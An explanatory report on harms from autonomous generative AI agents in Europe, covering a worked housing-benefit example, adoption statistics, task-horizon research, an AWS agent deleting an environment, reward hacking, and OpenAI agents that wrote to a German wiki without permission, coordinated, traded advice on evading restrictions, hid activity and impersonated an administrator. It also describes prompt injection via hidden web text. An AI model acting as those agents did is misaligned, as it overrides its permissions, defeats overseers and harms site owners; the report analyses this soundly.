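# Unintended Consequences of Autonomous Decisions by Generative AI in Europe

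## What it means for a generative AI system to decide, and where this happens in Europe

A generative AI model is a computer program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or other content. Most people know these models as chatbots, which answer a person's question and leave the person to decide what to do with the answer. Developers have also connected models to other software, so that a model's output can send an email, change a record or order a payment. A system that plans steps and acts through other software with little human direction is called an AI agent. An agent makes an autonomous decision when one of its choices takes effect without a person approving that particular choice.

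Public bodies and firms in the EU, the UK and other European states such as Ukraine have begun to let generative AI systems make some decisions. Such a system can underpay a benefit, delete a record or order the wrong goods even though nobody who built, deployed or used it wanted that result. The likelihood and spread of such harm depend first on how the system reaches a decision and what it may do without human approval.

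### How text becomes an action

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time selecting a likely continuation of the text so far. This text changes nothing outside the computer on its own, but it can include a tool call, which names an operation and its details in a fixed format, such as sending a particular letter to a particular address. Ordinary software around the model detects the call, carries out the operation and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The next output may be another tool call, a message to a person or a statement that the task is finished.

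The deploying organisation gives the model a goal, some instructions and a list of tools. The model produces a plan and a first tool call, the software returns the result, and the model uses it to generate the next step. This loop continues until the model produces a stopping message or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties that distinguish agents: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change something outside themselves, and adjust the plan after seeing the results. The paper considers tool use the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent more loosely, as something that receives input from its environment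 and executes actions that may affect that environment. The Commission admits that people use the term inconsistently. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them.

A generative AI system "decides" when it produces one of several possible outputs and the surrounding software acts on it. Using the word this way makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. Older benefits software also settled cases without a clerk, but a programmer had written each rule and could point to the line that produced the result. An agent's instructions are in everyday language, which leaves a good deal open, and much of the deciding happens when the model's output fills those gaps.

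### One housing-benefit application, step by step

A hypothetical municipality uses an agent to process applications for housing benefit. Under its one-page instructions, the agent must check that the application is complete, verify who lives at the address, work out monthly income from the last three payslips and calculate the benefit. It may approve clear cases below €300 a month and must send the rest to a caseworker. It can query the population register, read uploaded documents, write to applicants, edit the case file and order payments.

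A woman who works part-time applies for herself and her daughter. The software passes her application and the instructions to the model, which produces a plan to check the household first, then her income, and then do the calculation. Nothing outside the system has changed yet, but the plan determines which checks the agent will make, and nobody at the town hall has seen it.

The agent queries the register, which shows three people at the address, while the application lists two. The instructions do not cover a mismatch, so the model could produce a referral to a caseworker, a question to the applicant, or the next step in the plan. It produces a letter asking the applicant to explain within fourteen days, and the software sends it. This is the first choice to take effect without approval. The applicant now faces a deadline, and her case is on hold.

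She replies that her adult son moved out in August and attaches his new tenancy agreement. The agent treats the agreement as sufficient proof and enters a household of two in the case file. That entry also takes effect without approval. Unless the agent has logged its reasons, anyone who opens the file later will see a household of two with no explanation of how the agent reached that figure.

The agent then reads the applicant's three payslips, which are for €1,400, €1,400 and €1,850. The largest includes €450 in holiday pay. The town's regulations exempt one-off payments, but whoever wrote the agent's page of instructions left that out. The agent averages the payslips and gets a monthly income of €1,550, where a caseworker would have put €1,400. Benefit in this town falls by 40 cents for every euro of income, so the €150 difference costs the applicant €60 a month. The agent calculates an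 award of €236 instead of the correct €296. Because €236 is below €300, it records the award, sends her the notice and orders the payment without any person approving these actions.

Finally, the model writes a closing message and the software marks the case as complete. Stopping is also a choice that has an effect, because the file leaves the queue and no caseworker has a reason to reopen it.

The applicant is €720 a year short even though every tool worked. The register data were accurate enough to justify a question, the arithmetic was correct, and the agent stayed within its permissions.

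### How much an agent may do alone

The municipality could have set the agent up differently. In the most cautious setup, the agent only drafts a calculation and a letter, which a caseworker uses, rewrites or discards. With more autonomy, the agent prepares the complete action, and the software carries it out once a caseworker clicks to approve it. With still more, the agent acts without prior approval, and a caseworker might check one award in fifty at the end of the month, review a case only if the applicant complains, or never review any.

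Nannini and colleagues describe the same range, from systems that need confirmation for every action to systems that carry out many steps without any. They use "full autonomy" to mean that a system completes its task without approval, not that it picks its own goals, which they regard as science fiction.

These degrees of autonomy describe individual actions better than whole systems. One agent may query registers freely, send letters subject to a weekly spot check, and order payments only after someone clicks to approve them, so there is often no single answer to whether the system as a whole is autonomous. An organisation needs to check each tool separately to know what it has delegated.

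Approval also covers only what the approver sees. Suppose a caseworker must confirm every award, and her screen shows an income of €1,550 and a benefit of €236. If she clicks, she has approved the award, but the decision to count the holiday pay was taken several steps earlier and never appeared in front of her. (Even a well-informed approver may wave a bad decision through, which is a separate difficulty.)

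A €300 limit protects the town's budget, because a caseworker reviews larger payments, but it protects the applicant less. If she had been entitled to €340, the same mistake would have reduced her award to €280, and the case would not have gone to the caseworker, who might have caught the error.

Later review is also weak because it comes after the decision has taken effect. Even if the municipality corrects a record and pays arrears, it cannot undo the months in which a family fell behind on the rent.

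### Harm that nobody aimed at

An unintended consequence is a harmful result that neither the developer, the deploying organisation nor the user aimed for. The missing €60 is a clear example, because the developer sold a tool for reading documents, the town wanted faster decisions, and the applicant wanted her benefit.

An unintended consequence can be foreseen. The town may know from a trial run that the agent gets one award in fifty wrong and switch it on anyway, because applicants used to wait four months. The wrong awards are still unintended, because nobody seeks them. But the town has accepted them, and people can fairly ask it to justify that. If the town had instead told the agent to look for any ground to refuse, the refusals would be town policy rather than an unintended consequence, whatever the software contributed.

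Misuse differs because someone intends the wrong result. For example, a fraudster might use a model to forge payslips, an official might instruct the agent to delay applications from people with foreign names, or an applicant might upload a document containing text that human readers cannot see but that steers the agent towards approval. The hidden text is a borderline case because it exploits a weakness the developer did not intend, but it is still misuse because the applicant set out to produce the wrong award.

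The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, an organisation checks who is using the system and for what purpose. These checks would not have helped the woman with the holiday pay, whose case needed better instructions or a rule that sends unusual payslips to a person. A wrongly approved award looks the same in the accounts whether the agent misread a document or somebody tampered with it, and the organisation can tell which happened only from the record of instructions, documents and tool calls.

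### How widely Europe uses AI, and how little of that is known to be autonomous

Official statistics measure the use of AI in general much better than they measure autonomous decisions. The share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, on the European Data Portal. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. It also reports that the most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms, while only 8.8% used AI to generate written or spoken language. Generating language is closer to the technology behind agents than AI use in general is.

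National figures for 2026 suggest that the EU average is already out of date. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistics office. In Finland, the share rose 17 percentage points in a year to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. Large language models were the most common type, used by 18% of firms. Only 10% of the firms using AI described their use as extensive.

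In the EU, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used a generative AI tool in the three months before the survey, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The share was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. In Norway, which is outside the EU, the overall share was 56%.

These percentages don't measure the use of agents, because they count a firm that translates its emails with AI the same as one that lets AI pay its suppliers. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, comes closer. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those users had adopted agentic AI, or roughly 1% of businesses.

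The interviews, however, date from February to May 2025, and much has changed since. The sample also left out public administration, health and education, where many decisions about people's lives are made. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so the survey could not detect tools that staff had adopted on their own. That gap may be large, since ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, well above the share of firms reporting any use. Reported use also depends on who answers. In a survey of senior executives that ONS cites, 71% of UK firms reported using AI, about twice the official share.

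DSIT found that 84% of businesses using AI applied at least some human input or checking to its outputs or decisions, including 67% that applied a significant amount. Only 2% applied none. The businesses described their own practices, and "some checking" could mean a careful reading or a glance.

A Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 also produced a figure of 2%, but two reports on the survey describe that figure differently. Eurobarometer is the European Commission's opinion survey, and this edition covered small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. In The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2% is the share of decisions that were fully automated. In Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*, a Romanian report, it is the share of companies that use fully automated systems, while 90% say that people take the decisions. The difference matters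 because a small percentage of companies could account for a very large number of decisions. The survey also counted "algorithmic management", software that helps to allocate tasks, set schedules or assess staff, some of which contains no AI. Its headline figure, that 42% of the companies use AI or algorithmic management, therefore does not measure the adoption of agents. Most of those companies called their use limited and experimental.

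Full automation thus appears rare among the firms that answered these surveys. The figures do not show how rare it is in public offices or in the tools that employees set up for themselves.

### Systems with authority to act

The best-documented case of a generative system carrying out official business comes from Ukraine. Diia is the state's portal and app for public services, and in September 2025 the government added an assistant, Diia.AI, which runs on Google's Gemini Flash model. The assistant gives guidance on more than 150 services, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A global case study from Google*, and for a few services it also carries out the request. The OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) describes how a citizen can ask for an income certificate in ordinary words and receive the document in their account. The assistant moved to the mobile app in May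 2026, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) adds residency certificates and the payment of traffic fines to the list.

When a citizen asks for a certificate, Diia.AI acts, but the model seems to decide little beyond which service matches the request. The citizen has already chosen the outcome, and nobody's entitlement is in dispute, so much less is delegated to Diia.AI than to the hypothetical housing-benefit agent, which has to judge a claim. Fines are a little different because money moves, and because the ministry presents the assistant as offering services that fit a person's situation without waiting for a request. If the citizen confirms the fine and the amount before paying, a person has still approved the important step.

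The assistant operates on a smaller scale than its publicity suggests. By March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used it and had obtained just over 6,000 certificates through it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about three certificates for every hundred users, so most people apparently came for information or left without a document. razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) reported a million users within a week of the launch in the app, but that figure does not show how many completed a transaction. Much of this evidence also originates with the government that runs the service, including the OECD entry, which Ukraine's national contact point supplied. The user counts do not measure how often the assistant picks the wrong service or fails to deliver.

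The evidence for private business is weaker. Nannini and colleagues list what agents typically do in each field, as a basis for legal analysis. Their table describes categories and does not show what any particular European company has allowed its system to do.

In customer service, AI agents are described as looking up a customer's order history, answering the query, processing refunds or changing orders, and escalating some cases to staff. Issuing a refund without an employee's approval is an autonomous decision. So is not escalating a case, because that determines which complaints staff read. Customer service was the most common use in the Eurobarometer survey, at 47% of the companies using AI or algorithmic management, but that figure includes systems that only suggest a reply.

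A typical finance agent extracts data from invoices, compares the invoices with purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment. Because approval comes before payment, the agent only advises on whether to pay. Before that, however, it judges alone whether the invoice and order match, and an approver who sees only "matched" on the screen has little reason to look further.

Shopping has the thinnest evidence of the four fields. An agent that orders goods for a consumer commits that person's money and enters into a contract, so it does more than advise if no one confirms the purchase. Eurostat sorts individual use of generative AI into private, professional and educational purposes, so a person who asked for a recipe and one whose assistant bought the ingredients would both count as private users.

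### Five ways harm arises or grows

The housing-benefit agent can make a simple error, as it did with the holiday pay, and each later step then builds on the wrong figure. It can exceed its authority, for instance by searching the register for the son's new household when the town gave it access only to check the applicant's. The same error harms more people if two hundred municipalities buy systems built on the same model and all of them count holiday pay as income, and moving to the next town then doesn't help. Interaction between systems can spread the error, for example when a housing association's software takes the €1,550 from the case file and raises the rent. Weak or eroded human judgement can also let errors through. A caseworker who confirms two hundred awards a day stops opening the payslips, and after some years the office may have nobody left who remembers that holiday pay does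 not count as income.

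## How mistakes arise and build up over a long task

The housing-benefit agent underpaid the applicant because its instructions left out one rule. The later steps were correct, and none of them exposed the error. In a longer task, an agent has more chances to make a mistake like this, and more later steps can build on it.

### Where a wrong step comes from

A language model generates likely text, which can be false. If an agent needs the rent ceiling for a household of two and does not look it up, the model may produce a plausible figure that appears in no regulation. It may also produce one that was correct when the developer collected the training data but has since changed. The software uses either figure in the calculation just as it would use the correct one.

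*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a test in which the US company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and lost money. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic later repeated the test with newer models and a second agent acting as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Some of these losses came from people testing what the agent would give them, so they don't measure how often it fails with ordinary customers.

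An instruction can also be ambiguous. The municipality's agent must verify who lives at the address, but its instructions do not cover a son who studies in another city and comes home at weekends. The agent may count him or leave him out, and the award depends on the size of the household.

An agent can lose an instruction given at the start of a task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent often replaces earlier steps with a summary. Suppose an applicant has left a violent partner and asks the town to write only to her sister's address. If the summary omits her request, the agent may take her address from the population register and send the next letter to the partner's home.

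Tool results can mislead an agent even when the tool works. A search for "Mueller" in a residents' register may return nothing because the register spells the name "Müller". The agent may then record that the person does not live in the area, although the search showed only that no entry matched that spelling.

The model also receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. It may therefore follow a sentence in an email or on a web page as though the deploying organisation had written it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such a sentence on purpose. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an incident in which hidden text on a web page led an agent to send its user's login details to an outside server. That was misuse, but the same weakness can cause harm that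 nobody intended. A landlord's letter might contain the routine line "please send all future correspondence to our office", and an agent that treats this as an instruction could change the applicant's contact address.

### How small error rates add up

The simplest calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent and that one failure ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time at 99% success per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right. At 99% per step, a benefit claim with only twenty steps would go wrong about 18% of the time.

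Real tasks differ from this calculation partly because agents can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent enters a case number that does not exist, the software returns an error message and the agent can correct the entry. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research non-profit METR, examined samples of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. The agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. The holiday-pay case had both problems, because no error message appeared and nobody told the agent to look up the town's exemptions.

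Errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of cases. The holiday-pay mistake affects every applicant whose payslips include holiday pay and nobody else. This clustering can make the overall success rate much higher than *p*ⁿ suggests. Suppose an agent averages one error per hundred steps, but all its errors fall on a tenth of its cases. Over 100 steps, it gets about 90% of cases right, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. The other tenth almost always go wrong, and running the agent again will rarely help those applicants.

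In METR's data, an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 METR tasks. For 83% of the combinations of system and task, all the attempts had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

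### How long a task an agent can complete

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Both horizons refer to human working time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

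To find these horizons, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs each agent about six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to human working time, and finds the working times at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

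In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. This is the *p*ⁿ calculation with very small steps, and it works like radioactive decay. If *h* is the 50% horizon, an agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h*. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

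Setting this probability to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes or less.

Measured pairs of 50% and 80% horizons show a wider gap. Ord cites METR's pair for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the pair for GPT-5. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's chart before the chart's revision in November 2026. The model's 50% horizon is beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

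| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more (unreliable) | about 4 hours | at most about 0.25 |

The lower ratios mean that success declines more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts. This may be because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord came to this view in 2026, and Zhao quotes him as concluding that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

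Zhao objects that METR's curves cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within every task, but its 50% horizon is 30 minutes for half the tasks and eight hours for the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.22, well below the 0.32 expected if all tasks had the same constant failure rate, even though the failure rate never falls during a task.

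Zhao instead compares how often one run succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For the five frontier models in METR's older task suite, this comparison is evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes, among other things, that runs from different batches are independent, which cannot be checked with METR's data. A rising failure rate would explain the pattern, but so would human working time being a poor measure of some tasks' difficulty. Deployers would have reason to check more closely early in a task if the failure rate falls, and near the end if it rises.

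METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite behind these figures. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

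The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that this difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. That figure alone does not show how short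 a task must be for an organisation to rely on the result.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's original tasks are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Its human completion times reflect a newcomer with little background knowledge, not an employee who knows the job. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

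The reliability of OpenAI's agents varies widely with the task. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The increase may therefore partly reflect a different mix of tasks.

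Naam uses company data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of four hours on METR's tests. Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used, because Naam notes that a specialist may work up to ten times faster than the skilled newcomer on whom METR bases its times. Even so, a deployer should not assume that an agent with a four-hour horizon on METR's tests will reliably complete tasks that take the deployer's own staff four hours.

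AA-AnalystAgent, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to office work. Models answer questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance, spent on medical transport. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which relays OpenAI's own results.

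The model therefore got 37.5% of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts. An office that asks each question once could expect a wrong answer 7.5% of the time if the model missed each of those questions only once, and 37.5% of the time if it missed them on every attempt. Repeating a question would expose an occasional mistake but not one that the model makes every time. The test covers only answers, so it does not measure what happens when an agent goes on to change a record or make a payment.

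### Mistakes that an organisation can and cannot undo

The harm from a wrong step depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. If an agent enters the wrong household size and a caseworker notices before the award goes out, she can correct the entry and the applicant loses nothing. But correcting the address in the file does not stop the violent partner from reading the letter already sent to his home.

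Many actions can be only partly reversed. A town can recover an overpayment, but the family may already have spent the money. A shop may accept a return but refuse to refund the delivery charge. An action is often easy to reverse within an hour but hard to reverse after a week, because other people have begun to rely on it. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent that places orders or carries out transactions may have no "safe state" to return to. Stopping the agent does not reverse the actions it has already taken.

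Success rates don't show how serious a mistake is, because they count a misspelt note and a deleted archive equally as failures. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right may suit a task in which people can correct every mistake, yet be unacceptable where a mistake could destroy the only copy of a file. A deployer can reduce the danger by making actions easier to reverse, for example by having the software keep deleted records for thirty days or hold payments overnight.

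A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows how a deletion can disrupt a working system. The outage, in mainland China, involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter. A system that customers used was unavailable for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

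Amazon disputes the cause, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The two accounts are compatible on this point, because the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and its own output led it to do so. Neither account describes Kiro as bypassing a control, which would be a different kind of failure.

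The accounts also differ on the extent of the outage. Amazon calls it brief and says it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to track their spending. An Amazon spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the interruption was limited to one of the company's 39 regions worldwide. That region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon also says it received no customer enquiries about the interruption. Gardhouse and Oueslati's description of a "regional outage" is too broad, since neither the newspaper nor Amazon reported that the whole region went down.

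The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder reports that the company had earlier said that a second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

After the December outage, AWS began requiring peer review for access to live systems. A reviewer who sees a plan to delete an environment can ask whether a smaller change would be enough.

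## How systems go beyond what they were authorised to do

Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted an environment that its permissions allowed it to delete. Other agents have done things that their operators had ruled out, such as posting on a website that they had permission only to read. These agents worked effectively towards a result but used methods that nobody had permitted. Unlike the housing-benefit agent, they did not misread a document or miss a rule.

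### When the measure leaves something out

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, software or another model scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score covers only what the developer has found a way to measure, so other things people care about, such as fairness to a patient or respect for someone else's website, do not affect the training unless the developer adds them to the score.

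Specification gaming, which developers often call reward hacking, means meeting the stated measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Most of these shortcuts are still simple, such as finding the answers on a public website, but OpenAI reports that they have become more complex as its models have become more capable.

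Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten the waiting list for knee surgery, and measures success by the number of names on the list. The agent writes to all 900 patients, gives them a week to confirm they still want the operation, and removes the 300 who do not reply. The list is now a third shorter, but nobody has had surgery, and some of the 300 failed to reply only because they were away. This is specification gaming, because the result is a success by the hospital's own measure.

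Now suppose the developer had trained the agent with a better measure, which checked every removal against the patient's medical notes and penalised the agent for removing anyone who still needed surgery. In the training records, however, every patient who had been out of contact for a year had already had the operation elsewhere. Removing these patients earned the full reward, so the agent learned to remove anyone who had been out of contact for a year. At a hospital where people wait two years, it removes patients who still need surgery. This is called goal misgeneralisation: the agent pursues a learned goal that matched the intended one only in training.

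The developer's score would have counted these later removals as errors, but the training records included no such patients. Because the score was sound, better training records would help. The hospital that counts names needs a different measure, such as the number of patients treated, because more records would not fix its problem.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them to pursue the wrong goal.

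An agent can do either of these things without exceeding its authority. If the hospital let the agent remove names, both removals were within its permissions. If the hospital let it only read the list and suggest removals, and it found a way to delete names anyway, it exceeded its authority.

### Thousands of messages on a German programmers' wiki

DSEwiki is a German-language website for software developers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, began posting on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The Brussels Times reported that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it.

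Four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They published their findings on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter reported them for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

The researchers concluded that the agents were doing a timed research task. Each agent had to look up information on the web over several rounds, with far less time after the first, according to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report from the German news agency dpa-AFX. Some agents received questions that others had already answered. The agents used the wiki to share answers and links, and to tell each other which questions might come next. They also exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's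 restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

Copying answers from the wiki was specification gaming if OpenAI scored only whether correct answers arrived in time. But the technology site tbreak notes that the researchers did not establish exactly which test or training task the agents were doing, and OpenAI did not comment on these details.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting on another, DSEwiki, on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started to delete the posts. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June, one agent warned the others that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began to make backup copies. Some posed as one of the site's administrators. The real administrator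 could not delete posts as fast as new ones appeared.

Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site on 21 June, browsing as a person would, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The editing stopped the next day. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had discovered the posts and shut the agents down. A last burst of edits, on another topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

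These dates explain why reports disagree about how long the episode lasted. Nearly all the activity on DSEwiki fell within the four weeks from 24 May to 22 June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says the episode lasted roughly two months, which is about right only if it is measured from the first test edits elsewhere to the July burst.

The number of messages also varies between reports. Seetharaman and Satter wrote of more than 15,000 edits on DSEwiki, while the researchers counted roughly 17,000 there and roughly 18,000 across all the sites they examined. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) gives all three figures. AFP and the dpa-AFX report attribute all 18,000 to DSEwiki, apparently by mistake. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, but this is not a count of agents, since one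 agent could have used several.

About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This evidence was circumstantial, since anyone can choose such a name or rent servers from Microsoft, but OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

### What OpenAI said about the wiki

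Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, which Reuters and the researchers had declined to share. In a statement the next day, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". It described this as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. It had considered the episode similar to cases it had already published as research, and said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such events. The company has sent an incident report to the European Commission.

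OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the posts. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer when asked why it had waited. Two people familiar with the matter had told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Others said that efforts to widen an internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. If the researchers are right that OpenAI staff found the posts on 21 June, the company waited about eleven weeks before publicly acknowledging them.

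The two sides also disagree about how serious some of the conduct was. The researchers found attempts to tamper with the website itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputes that description.

Researchers reported agent activity on at least 12 more websites, including close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher (Fortune, 2026). Much of this activity remains unconfirmed. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, found some of the sites by having his own AI agent search for similar patterns. Such similarities are weaker evidence than OpenAI's admission about its own agents.

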